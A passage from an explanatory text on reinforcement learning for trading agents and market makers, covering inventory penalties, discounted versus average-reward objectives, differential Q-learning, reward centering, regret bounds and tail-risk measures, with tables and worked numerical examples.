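| | Penalty | 0.617 | 0.572 | 0.699 |
| | Penalized reward | 0.681 | 0.665 | 0.596 |
| Fixed fee, quadratic penalty | Profit | 0.492 | 0.478 | 0.452 |
| | Penalty | 0.238 | 0.237 | 0.271 |
| | Penalized reward | 0.254 | 0.241 | 0.181 |
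| Fixed fee, hard cap | Profit | 0.901 | 0.856 | 0.842 |

The agents in the first market earned on average 98% of the reference reward without noise and 88% with it. The worst agent with noise earned only 61%. The agents with noise made almost the same average profit as the reference policy but took 13% more risk, as measured by the penalty.

Using the squared-profit penalty would probably not have made this test much harder, because most of the noise that slows learning comes from profit. The reference policy's typical position in the first market is about 1.4 units, so with a noise standard deviation of 10, its profit has a standard deviation of about 14 per step. The squared-profit penalty would have added noise with a standard deviation of about 0.9.

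During training, profit approached the reference level before the penalized reward did. Chaouki and colleagues conclude that the agents first learned to follow the signal and limit trading costs, and later refined their risk control. The shape of the objective helps explain this order. The quadratic penalty is negligible for small positions, so the signal initially affects the reward much more than the penalty does. The reward is also almost flat near the best position. Without trading costs, a position 10% too large lowers the reward by only 1% from its maximum, which is hard to detect in noisy data.

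The hard cap was the most difficult to learn, even though its best policy is simple to state. The simulator cut any position above the cap back to the cap. An agent that chose ten times the cap therefore received the same reward as one that chose exactly the cap, so the critic provided no gradient to move the actor back toward it. Half of the 16 agents diverged, even without noise in their rewards.

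Chaouki and colleagues fixed this by subtracting from the reward a smooth barrier that rises steeply when the requested position is about 25% above the cap. A constant penalty and an exponential one did not work. With the barrier, all the agents converged without noise. Some still failed to converge with noise, even though the researchers had reduced its standard deviation from 10 to 4 for this market. The table includes only agents that converged, so it makes the cap look easier to handle than it was.

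### A market maker with and without a penalty

Cheridito and Weiss measured how a penalty of 0.01 times the absolute size of the inventory affects a learning market maker's profit. The market maker trades for ten minutes, revises its orders every 30 seconds, and must close its position at the end. It can place at most 2 lots per decision in one version and 20 in the other, where a lot is the smallest tradable quantity.

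They used three simulated markets. The first contains only noise traders, who send orders at random. The second adds tactical traders, who buy when waiting buy orders outnumber waiting sell orders and sell when the reverse is true. The third also includes strategic traders, who respond to a smoothed version of the same imbalance and so cause longer price trends. These trends hurt the market maker, because customers tend to buy from it just before the price rises and sell to it just before the price falls.

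The table gives the mean and standard deviation of profit over 10,000 test episodes, measured in price ticks and divided by the maximum number of lots. The figures exclude the penalty, so they are comparable.

| Market | Lots | Mean, no penalty | Standard deviation, no penalty | Mean, with penalty | Standard deviation, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | 2 | 7.95 | 8.20 | 6.03 | 2.81 |
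| Noise traders | 20 | 5.35 | 2.39 | 4.66 | 1.41 |
| Noise and tactical | 2 | 9.55 | 3.05 | 9.11 | 2.20 |
| Noise and tactical | 20 | 5.72 | 1.28 | 5.68 | 1.03 |
| Noise, tactical and strategic | 2 | 9.05 | 3.55 | 8.55 | 2.40 |
| Noise, tactical and strategic | 20 | 5.16 | 1.35 | 4.99 | 1.07 |

In the noise market with 2 lots, the penalty cut the standard deviation by 66% and mean profit by 24%. In the other cases, it cut the standard deviation by 20 to 41% and mean profit by 1 to 13%. Requiring the agent to close its position at the end was a poor substitute for the penalty. When Cheridito and Weiss let the unpenalized agent keep up to half its maximum number of lots at the end, the standard deviation in the noise market with 2 lots rose only from 8.20 to 8.36.

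Cheridito and Weiss suggest that a fixed penalty does not control inventory effectively when trading activity depends on the state of the market. Their results support the weaker conclusion that the penalty had less risk to remove in the markets with tactical traders, because unpenalized agents there already had much steadier profits. With tactical traders and 20 lots, the penalty cut the standard deviation of profit by a fifth and barely reduced the average.

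However, the fixed coefficient suits different owners in different markets. Suppose an owner values profit, measured as in the table, at its mean minus γ/2 times its variance. In the noise market with 2 lots, the penalized agent is better for any owner whose γ is above about 0.065 per tick. In the market with all three kinds of trader and 20 lots, that threshold is about 0.50. A designer who wants to serve the same owner in both markets should therefore adjust the penalty between them.

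### Whether a penalty can raise profit

The penalty lowered mean profit in all six comparisons, as expected of agents that learn well. No policy can have a higher expected profit than the one that maximizes expected profit. If a penalized agent earns more than an unpenalized one, the unpenalized agent must have failed to find that policy or had an objective that differed from expected profit in some other way.

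Fernández Vicente (2025), in *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that a penalty helps a market maker's profitability as well as limiting its inventory. His agents traded in two-hour sessions of a simulated stock market. He gave them several rewards, including one with his own penalty, which depends on the size of the inventory relative to a limit that rises with the agent's cash. The table shows the average value of the agents' cash and inventory in testing, in thousands, from a starting value of 10,000.

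| Reward | Average value | Average inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Spread earned minus hedging costs | 8,338 | 16,569 |
| Same, minus a penalty on absolute inventory | 10,107 | −32 |
| Full profit, no penalty | 12,399 | – |
| Full profit, penalty strength 0.2 | 12,833 | −183 |
| Full profit, penalty strength 0.5 | 11,688 | 199 |
| Full profit, penalty strength 1 | 10,176 | −8 |

His benchmark without a penalty is the reward in the top row, which omits changes in the value of inventory. This reward does not fall when the shares the agent owns lose value, so the agent has little reason to avoid large positions. Adding a penalty raised the average value from 8,338 to 10,107, but mainly by making up for this omission. Including the change in inventory value, without any penalty, raised the average much more.

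The fairer comparison is between the two agents whose rewards include full profit, one with no penalty and one with a penalty strength of 0.2. The small penalty raised the average gain by 18%, from 2,399 to 2,833. It may have made learning easier, or it may have compensated for the low discount factor. Fernández Vicente set β to 0.6, so the agents looked only about two and a half steps ahead and gave too little weight to the cost of getting rid of inventory later. A small penalty can stand in for that cost, much as changed coefficients corrected the trader with β = 0 earlier. Stronger penalties reduced profit, and a strength of 1 eliminated more than 90% of the unpenalized agent's gain.

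Bakshaev (2020), in *Market-making with reinforcement-learning (SAC)*, introduced a penalty specifically to help an agent learn. His market maker receives orders from clients and can offset them by trading on an exchange. The simulated price has no predictable part, so holding a position earns nothing on average, but an untrained agent may overestimate the value of large positions after a lucky gain on one. Bakshaev subtracted from the reward a penalty that grows exponentially with the position, ended any simulation in which the position went far beyond its limit, and restricted the size of each hedging trade.

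The agent learned to offset its clients' orders, but Bakshaev did not compare it with one trained without the penalty, so the penalty's own benefit is unknown. The penalty may also have caused a problem late in training, when the agent sometimes switched between the largest permitted purchase and the largest permitted sale from one step to the next. Bakshaev suspects that the large penalties at the start of training made the later rewards too small by comparison.

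The barrier that Chaouki and colleagues used is better evidence that a penalty can help learning. Half the agents failed without it, even though it leaves the goal almost unchanged. An agent that requests exactly the permitted maximum loses less than 0.001 per step to the penalty, compared with an average reward of about 0.9.

To test whether an inventory penalty has the same effect, a designer can train one agent with the penalty, then remove the penalty and continue training. If this agent ends up earning more than one trained for just as long without a penalty, the penalty helped it learn. If the advantage disappears when both agents use a β close to one, the penalty was probably compensating for short-sightedness.

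### Changing the penalty after training

When volatility changes, an owner with a constant γ needs a new penalty coefficient φ, and an agent trained with the old one no longer has the best policy. Retraining can be slow. One way to avoid it is to predict profit and inventory separately, then combine the predictions using the current φ.

Suppose an agent has learned two policies. One is expected to earn $100 with a total squared inventory of 400, and the other $80 with a total of 100. With φ at $0.05, they are worth $80 and $75 after the penalty. With φ at $0.10, they are worth $60 and $70, so the agent should switch to the more cautious policy. It can make this comparison without new experience, but a policy it has never learned may be better than both at the new coefficient.

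Fernández Vicente applies the idea with two sets of neural networks, one that estimates future profit and another that estimates future inventory penalties and hedging costs. The agent chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of the two estimates, and its operator sets the weight.

Asadulaev (2026), in *Zero-shot adaptation to order book dynamics*, gives a method that also recalculates the policy. Its reward is a weighted sum of four quantities: profit, inventory, squared inventory, and losses from trading just before the price moves against the market maker. The weight on squared inventory is −φ. The weight on inventory itself lets the designer specify a target other than zero, because

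−φ(x − θ)² = −φx² + 2φθx − φθ²,

and the last term doesn't depend on the agent's actions. A target of θ therefore corresponds to a weight of 2φθ on inventory.

Asadulaev's market maker predicts the future total of each quantity and multiplies the totals by the weights. The weights affect which future actions are best, and therefore the totals, so the program recomputes the totals when the weights change. It works backward over a short horizon and a small grid of inventories, much as in the earlier dynamic programming examples. No neural network needs retraining, but the method relies on a simple model of how prices move and customers arrive. The program estimates the model's parameters from recent data.

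The method also estimates the weights from recent trading results. A φ that depends on how profitable inventory has recently been no longer measures how much the owner dislikes risk. Asadulaev limits this problem by mixing the estimate with a standard penalty and preventing the weight on squared inventory from becoming positive. Otherwise, a few lucky trades could make the market maker seek risk. An owner with a fixed γ could instead set φ to γσ²/2, using the latest volatility estimate and ignoring recent profits.

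Asadulaev tested the method on about 14 hours of bitcoin trading data. It returned 0.22%, while two standard market-making strategies each lost about 0.18%. But it made about a tenth as many trades, so trading less may explain the result more than adapting the penalty does. Asadulaev describes the test as a controlled simulation, not as evidence that the method would work in live trading, partly because the program had to reconstruct the order data and approximate which orders customers would have filled.

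### Reporting profit, risk and reward separately

Researchers who train an agent with a penalty should report the penalty coefficient and the agent's average profit after trading costs, risk, and penalized reward. For risk, they can give the standard deviation of profit and the average squared position. Judged by profit alone, the noise-trained agents of Chaouki and colleagues would have looked as good as the reference policy. One of the 16 averaged a profit of 1.674, 29% above the reference, but no agent in that group had a penalized reward above 0.671.

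Penalized rewards are comparable only if they use the same coefficient, because a higher coefficient lowers the reward of every policy that holds a position. To compare agents trained with different penalties, researchers can calculate each agent's score under every coefficient used in training. The agent trained with a given coefficient should score highest under it. If an agent trained with a penalty scores highest when the coefficient is zero, the unpenalized agent has not learned its objective well. Cheridito and Weiss give the scores at zero, where the unpenalized agent scores highest every time, but readers cannot tell from the means and standard deviations which agent has the higher penalized reward.

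Results should also cover several training runs. With 10,000 test episodes, the standard error of each mean in the market-making table is at most 0.08 ticks, but this reflects only the randomness in testing a given agent. Training the same algorithm again can produce a very different agent. In the first market of Chaouki and colleagues, the penalized rewards of agents trained with noise ranged from 0.415 to 0.671, though the agents differed only in random seed.

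## Learning when the goal is a long-run average

Most reinforcement learning software needs a discount factor, so a designer who cares about average profit often trains the agent on discounted profit but judges it on the average. Chaouki and colleagues, for example, used an algorithm that discounted rewards, but the reference policy in their first market is the one with the best average reward.

Maximizing discounted reward and maximizing average reward can lead to different choices. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an agent that can repeat either of two loops of errands, one averaging 1 point per step and the other 2. If the discount factor β is below about 0.80, the agent chooses the loop that averages 1, because the better loop gives its reward later.

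### Whether discounting defines a goal

Raising β fixes that example, but in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) object to discounting itself in tasks that never end. A policy is usually called optimal if it has the highest discounted value from every state. Such a policy exists when the agent can store a separate action for each state. With function approximation, the agent instead uses a neural network or another formula with fewer parameters than there are states, so it cannot represent every policy. Among the policies it can represent, the best one may depend on the starting state.

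The three-inventory market maker from earlier shows the difficulty if the program must use the same quote distance at every inventory. The penalty coefficient φ is still 0.1 and the discount rate is still 10% a minute.

| Quote distance | Discounted value, starting with no inventory | Discounted value, starting at +1 or −1 | Average reward per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.90 | $4.45 | $4.09 | $0.421 |
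| $1.20 | $4.46 | $4.00 | $0.415 |

The wider quote is better for a market maker that starts with no inventory, and the narrower quote is better for one that starts with some, so neither is better overall under this definition. Average reward gives a ranking because it is a single number for each policy.

A designer could rank policies by a weighted average of their discounted values across states. Naik and colleagues consider weighting each state by how likely the agent is to start there, but object that this gives too much importance to the beginning of an endless task. Weighting each state by the share of time the agent spends in it makes the ranking independent of the discount factor, because the weighted value times the discount rate always equals the average reward. With either quote, this market maker has no inventory a third of the time, so that state gets a weight of one third. For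 the $0.90 quote, the weighted value is $4.21, and multiplying it by the 10% discount rate gives the average reward of $0.421.

Common algorithms, however, don't maximize this weighted value. They choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state and ignore how that choice changes the time spent in each state, so β still affects their policies. Naik and colleagues add that moving β toward one doesn't solve this in practice, since many algorithms become unstable there and nobody knows in advance how close to one is close enough.

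I think the paper's title goes too far for some trading agents. Discounted value from a fixed starting point is a sound objective, and it suits a market maker that begins each day with no inventory. The ranking problem also disappears if the agent's formula can express the best policy. For the trader with quadratic costs, that policy is linear in the position and the signal at every β, so a linear formula can express it. The objection matters more for a neural network that trades around the clock.

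### Discounting as an aid to learning

The main argument for discounting is that agents often learn better with it, even when the goal is undiscounted reward. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, used proximal policy optimization to train simulated robots on tasks where the goal was total undiscounted reward over at most 1,000 steps. They tried discount factors of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1 in the critic, the network that estimates future reward. The best value was always below 1, and using 1 usually made performance worse.

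Lower variance explains part of this. To look for other causes, Zhang and colleagues gave the critic extra simulated transitions at each state, which should have reduced the variance. With a discount factor of 1, the extra data made performance significantly worse in four of six tasks. They concluded that it is harder for a network to learn a useful representation of the state when it must predict further ahead.

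Discounting can also help when data is limited. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) proves that, for several learning methods, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding a regularization term, which discourages the estimates from fitting noise. How much this helps depends on the amount and kind of data.

The average criterion also has technical drawbacks. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) points out that each round of dynamic programming is not guaranteed to shrink the largest error, as it is in discounted problems. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) notes that a tiny change in policy can change the average drastically. In the earlier exchange example, an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of connecting each period eventually averages $1, whereas one that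 never connects averages $0.

These replies defend discounting as a method, while Naik and colleagues mainly attack it as a goal. A designer can accept both positions by treating β as a setting of the algorithm and choosing the value that gives the best average reward. Dewanto and Gallagher cite a proof that, if β is high enough for the problem, an accurate enough solution of the discounted problem is also nearly optimal for the average.

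### The average-reward update

An agent can also learn the average directly. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q of the value of each action in each state. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, adapt it to the average criterion and call the result differential Q-learning. The agent also keeps an estimate of the gain g. After each action, it does three things:

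1. It calculates the error δ = reward − g + (highest Q in the next state) − (Q of the action it took).
2. It adds αδ to the Q of that action, where α is a step size.
3. It adds ηαδ to g, where η is a positive constant.

If δ is positive, the action turned out better than the estimates implied, so the agent raises both.

In a simple example, a market maker can hold either nothing or one lot. With no lot, it can buy from a customer or wait. Buying earns a spread of $5, less a $1 penalty for holding the lot, so the reward is $4. Waiting earns nothing. With one lot, it can keep the lot, for a reward of −$1, or sell it at a cost of $2. The best policy alternates between buying and selling and earns $2 every two periods, so the true g is $1 per period.

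In this example, α is 0.5, η is 0.2, and all the estimates start at zero. The agent buys, keeps the lot for one period as an experiment, sells it, and buys again.

| Action | Error δ | New Q of the action | New g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 4 − 0 + 0 − 0 = 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Keep | −1 − 0.4 + 0 − 0 = −1.4 | −0.7 | 0.26 |
| Sell | −2 − 0.26 + 2 − 0 = −0.26 | −0.13 | 0.234 |
| Buy | 4 − 0.234 − 0.13 − 2 = 1.636 | 2.818 | 0.398 |

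After four periods, the agent already prefers selling to keeping, even though selling has the lower immediate reward. This is because selling returns the agent to a state from which it can buy again, which is reflected in the +2 in the third row.

With enough experience, g approaches 1 and the Q values approach 3.5 for buying, 2.5 for waiting, 0.5 for selling and −1.5 for keeping. Only the differences between the Q values affect the agent's choices. Their levels depend on where the estimates started, because each update changes g by η times the change in the sum of the Q values. Here g is always 0.2 times that sum, so the sum approaches 5.

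Wan and colleagues prove that the estimates converge if the agent can get from any state to any other, the relative values are unique up to a constant, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and the agent keeps trying every action often enough. The proof covers only values stored in a table, not neural networks.

### From R-learning to reward centering

Schwartz introduced the idea of subtracting an estimated average in 1993, with R-learning. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) describes R-learning as structurally identical to Q-learning except that it updates values with the reward minus the average. Schwartz did not prove that R-learning converges. Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar later proved convergence for RVI Q-learning, which replaces the separate estimate of g with the value of a chosen reference state-action pair.

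The choice of reference can greatly affect how well RVI Q-learning works. Wan and colleagues tested it and Differential Q-learning on a queue with 10 servers, where the agent accepts or rejects customers of different priority. RVI Q-learning worked well when the reference was a common situation, such as having two free servers and a high-priority customer, but badly when the reference was rare. Differential Q-learning needs no reference and performed well over a wide range of settings.

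*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) applies the same subtraction to discounted learning. In the one-lot example with β = 0.99, the best policy is worth $101.51 with no lot and $98.49 with one. Both values include g/(1−β) = $100, and the agent needs only the $3 difference between them. With β = 0.999, the common part is $1,000. An agent that subtracts g from its rewards doesn't have to learn this part separately for every state.

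On the same kind of queue, ordinary Q-learning with β = 0.999 learned values of about 1,434, compared with 0.51 for the centered version. Ordinary Q-learning did worse as β approached 1, while the centered version kept improving up to β = 1. Adding a constant to every reward also disrupted ordinary Q-learning but not the centered version. In trading, a fixed data fee is such a constant. It doesn't affect decisions about positions, but it can slow learning if the agent doesn't center its rewards.

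These results weaken one argument for a low β, because some of the instability when β is near one comes from the large common value rather than from looking far ahead. But centering doesn't remove the noise in distant rewards. It is also unsuitable when an agent can end an episode early, because subtracting a constant from each step's reward then changes which policy is best.

*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested centering with neural networks and found that it improved or maintained the performance of every algorithm tried. The four average improvements reported for simulated robots range from 9% to 158%. Theory has advanced more slowly. The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports significant recent progress on average-reward algorithms but notes that many fundamental statistical questions remain open.

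### A trading agent with a running Sharpe ratio

By the late 1990s, traders had a learning rule based on running averages. John Moody and Matthew Saffell trained agents to improve the Sharpe ratio. Each agent held a long, short or neutral position of fixed size, and used its previous position as an input so it could account for trading costs. It adjusted its policy directly, without estimating the value of each state.

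A Sharpe ratio belongs to a whole series of profits, but the agent needs a reward in every period. Moody and Saffell kept a running average A of profit and a running average B of squared profit, both of which give a small weight to the newest observation. The differential Sharpe ratio is the rate at which the ratio changes as that weight increases from zero. For a new profit R, it equals

[B·(R − A) − ½A·(R² − B)] / (B − A²)^(3/2).

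Collecting the terms that contain R gives a positive multiple of

R − ½(A/B)·R².

This is the squared-profit reward that Ritter later derived from expected utility, with A/B in place of the risk-aversion coefficient γ. In the earlier example with 5 shares, profit has an average of $2.50 and a standard deviation of $50, so A/B is 0.001 per dollar, the same value of γ that led to 5 shares.

Because the agent adjusts this coefficient to its own results, the rule does not determine position size. For example, an agent that holds 10 shares has an A/B of 0.0005, and at that value 10 shares is the right position. Moody and Saffell avoided this problem by fixing the size. The adjustment also means that when average profit is negative, A/B is negative too, and the agent receives a bonus for variability.

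Ma and colleagues list slow convergence, noisy gradient estimates and sensitivity to step sizes as weaknesses of methods that learn by small adjustments to the policy. Their own dynamic programming procedure instead requires a model of the decision process.

### Regret, and what a wrong parameter costs

Algorithms with the same final policy can differ greatly in what they lose while learning. Regret measures this loss:

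regret(T) = g·T − expected total reward over T periods.

Boone and Gaujal (2025), in *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes*, note that even the best policy's expected total reward can differ from g·T by a bounded amount, depending on where it starts. If regret grows more slowly than T, the agent's average reward still approaches g.

An agent that never corrects an error in a parameter has regret proportional to T, because its policy's long-run average is lower than g by a fixed amount, which it loses in every period. The table shows this loss for the three-inventory market maker when it can set a separate quote for each inventory. The true price sensitivity of customers, κ, is 1 per dollar, but the market maker uses the policy that would be best for another value.

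| κ that the market maker assumes | Loss per minute | Regret after 10,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.07 cents | $7 |
| 1.1 | 0.25 cents | $25 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 cents | $89 |
| 2 | 9.9 cents | $990 |

Small errors in the assumed κ reduce the average reward only slightly. The average reward is highest when the assumed κ is correct, so its slope is zero there and the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error. Cutting the error from 10% to 5% removes almost three quarters of the loss.

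### Learning from filled and unfilled orders

Cao and colleagues use this property to show that a market maker can learn κ at little cost. They assume the market maker already knows how often customers arrive, which it can observe without trading. It cannot learn κ reliably by watching the market, because other market makers may change their quotes once it starts posting its own.

Each customer's decision whether to trade gives information about κ, because the probability of trading depends on κ. Suppose 100 customers see a quote $1 from the market price and 30 of them trade. The most likely κ is then −ln(0.30), or about 1.20 per dollar. When quotes vary in their distance from the market price, the program searches for the κ that makes the record of trades and non-trades most likely. It updates its estimate after each customer and quotes as if the estimate were correct.

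Early estimates of κ can be extreme. If every customer so far has traded, the most likely κ is zero, and the market maker would quote infinitely far from the price. Cao and colleagues add a term to the calculation that acts like one imaginary filled order and one imaginary unfilled order at a small distance. They also keep the estimate within limits that the designer believes contain the true value.

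The market maker never has to post a deliberately bad quote to learn, because it always quotes on at least one side and its normal quotes keep producing information. This relies on κ being the same for buyers and sellers. If κ differed between them, a market maker that had reached its inventory limit and stopped bidding would learn nothing about sellers until it bid again.

After n customers, the error in the estimate is typically proportional to 1/√n. With a true κ of 1 and quotes at $1, the standard error is about 0.13 after 100 customers and 0.013 after 10,000. The loss depends on the squared error, which is proportional to 1/n, and the sum of 1/n over N customers grows like ln N. To guarantee that the estimate stays close from then on, Cao and colleagues allow the squared error to be larger by a factor of ln n, and the sum of (ln n)/n grows like ½ln²N. Since customers arrive at a steady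 rate, expected regret is at most of order ln²T. If the loss were proportional to the error itself, the sum would grow like √N.

In 1,000 simulations of 1,000 seconds each, regret followed a ln²T curve more closely than a ln T curve. Cao and colleagues also simulated a market maker that learned κ in the same way but always quoted at 1/κ. Its estimate also converged, but its regret grew in proportion to T because its quotes did not depend on its inventory.

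The bound also assumes that κ never changes. In another simulation, κ jumped every 50 seconds. Programs that gave more weight to recent orders adapted after a short delay, and each jump added to the regret. If κ keeps jumping at a steady rate, regret is again proportional to T.

### Growth rates and their assumptions

Regret of order ln²T is low compared with most results. The table includes rates for other problems, taken from the literature review by Cao and colleagues.

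| Problem | Further assumption | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states and actions | None beyond the general setting | √T |
| Finitely many states and actions | Additional structure | ln T |
| Linear dynamics, convex costs | None beyond the general setting | √T |
| Linear dynamics, convex costs | Normal operation reveals the parameters | ln T |
| Market maker with unknown κ | Same κ on both sides, within known limits | At most ln²T |

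Linear-quadratic control, which includes the trader with quadratic costs, belongs to the third and fourth rows. An agent that always follows one linear rule can have trouble learning, because its trades are an exact function of its position and signal, so it cannot separate the effect of a trade from theirs. Adding random trades solves this but costs money. If their variance shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, the random trades and the remaining errors each cost about √T in total.

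A growth rate is of little use for judging short runs because it leaves out the constants. With equal constants, ln²T is larger than √T until T reaches about 5,500. Cao and colleagues don't know whether ln²T is the lowest rate possible in their problem.

Much of the advantage comes from having only one unknown number. Jin, Xu and Yang (2025), in *Adaptive Partitioning and Learning for Stochastic Control of Diffusion Processes*, assume only that the drift and volatility of the state change smoothly with the state and action. They also cite a result for the long-run average criterion that regret over T periods grows like T to the power 1 − 1/(2d + z + 3), where d is the number of state variables and z measures how much of the problem the agent must examine in detail. For a trader with two state variables, its position and its signal, and a z of 2, the power is 8/9, so ten times as many periods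 bring almost eight times as much regret.

An algorithm with low total regret can still perform badly for long stretches. Many algorithms for finite problems keep a policy until they have doubled their data on some action. Boone and Gaujal prove that when such an algorithm switches to a worse policy to gather information, it can keep that policy for longer and longer stretches as its history grows. They replace the doubling rule with one that ends these stretches sooner and mostly preserves the guarantees on total regret. Shorter stretches matter to a trading firm because a long losing spell in the third year may get the agent shut down.

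### Tail losses in the average criterion

Recent algorithms replace the variance penalty with conditional value at risk, another name for expected shortfall. This measure differs between the two earlier gambles, which have the same mean and variance. In the worst 5% of cases, the gamble with even odds loses $90 on average, and the one with a rare large loss loses $181.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that minimizes this measure for the loss in a typical period of a long run. The agent keeps three estimates:

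- The threshold v is the loss that the agent should exceed in only 5% of periods. After a larger loss, v rises by 0.95 times a step size, and otherwise it falls by 0.05 times the step size. It stops drifting when 5% of losses exceed it.
- The relative values come from an average-cost update much like the one above. In place of the actual loss, the agent uses v plus 20 times any excess over v. At the correct threshold, the average of this quantity is the conditional value at risk.
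- The policy moves gradually toward the actions with the lowest estimated cost.

The policy must change the most slowly, because the correct threshold depends on it. Here the penalty for a given loss changes as the agent learns, whereas the quadratic penalty for holding a given position is known in advance.

The estimates are also noisier. In the gamble with the rare loss, v is −$20.05, since even the fifth-worst outcome in 100 is a gain. When the $985 loss occurs, the algorithm records a cost of about $20,081, while the squared-profit penalty for the same loss is $485 if γ is 0.001 per dollar. An agent that learns about tails has to average over much larger shocks, and it can learn about the tails from only a small fraction of periods.

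Wang and colleagues prove that the policy converges to a local optimum if it comes close enough to one late enough in training. An earlier method by Rojas and Lee provably converges to the optimal conditional value at risk, but requires the agent to update all its estimates with balanced frequency. In tests on machine replacement and energy storage, neither of which involves trading, the newer method came closer to the best value on average.

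With this measure, as with expected shortfall, a trader with a signal would need a cap on its position. Like the quadratic penalty, the measure ignores whether bad periods come one after another.

In *Ergodic Risk Measures*, Rojas and Lee (2025) argue that agents that never stop learning should measure risk along the way. Measuring the risk of final wealth requires a final date. If that date is infinitely far off, the agent needs unlimited memory to calculate its risk, and if it is finite, the measure ignores everything that happens afterwards. They therefore require that an agent be able to calculate its risk from a finite stretch of experience and keep revising it. An average of variance penalties over recent periods also meets these requirements, so their argument does not favor conditional value at risk over the quadratic penalty.
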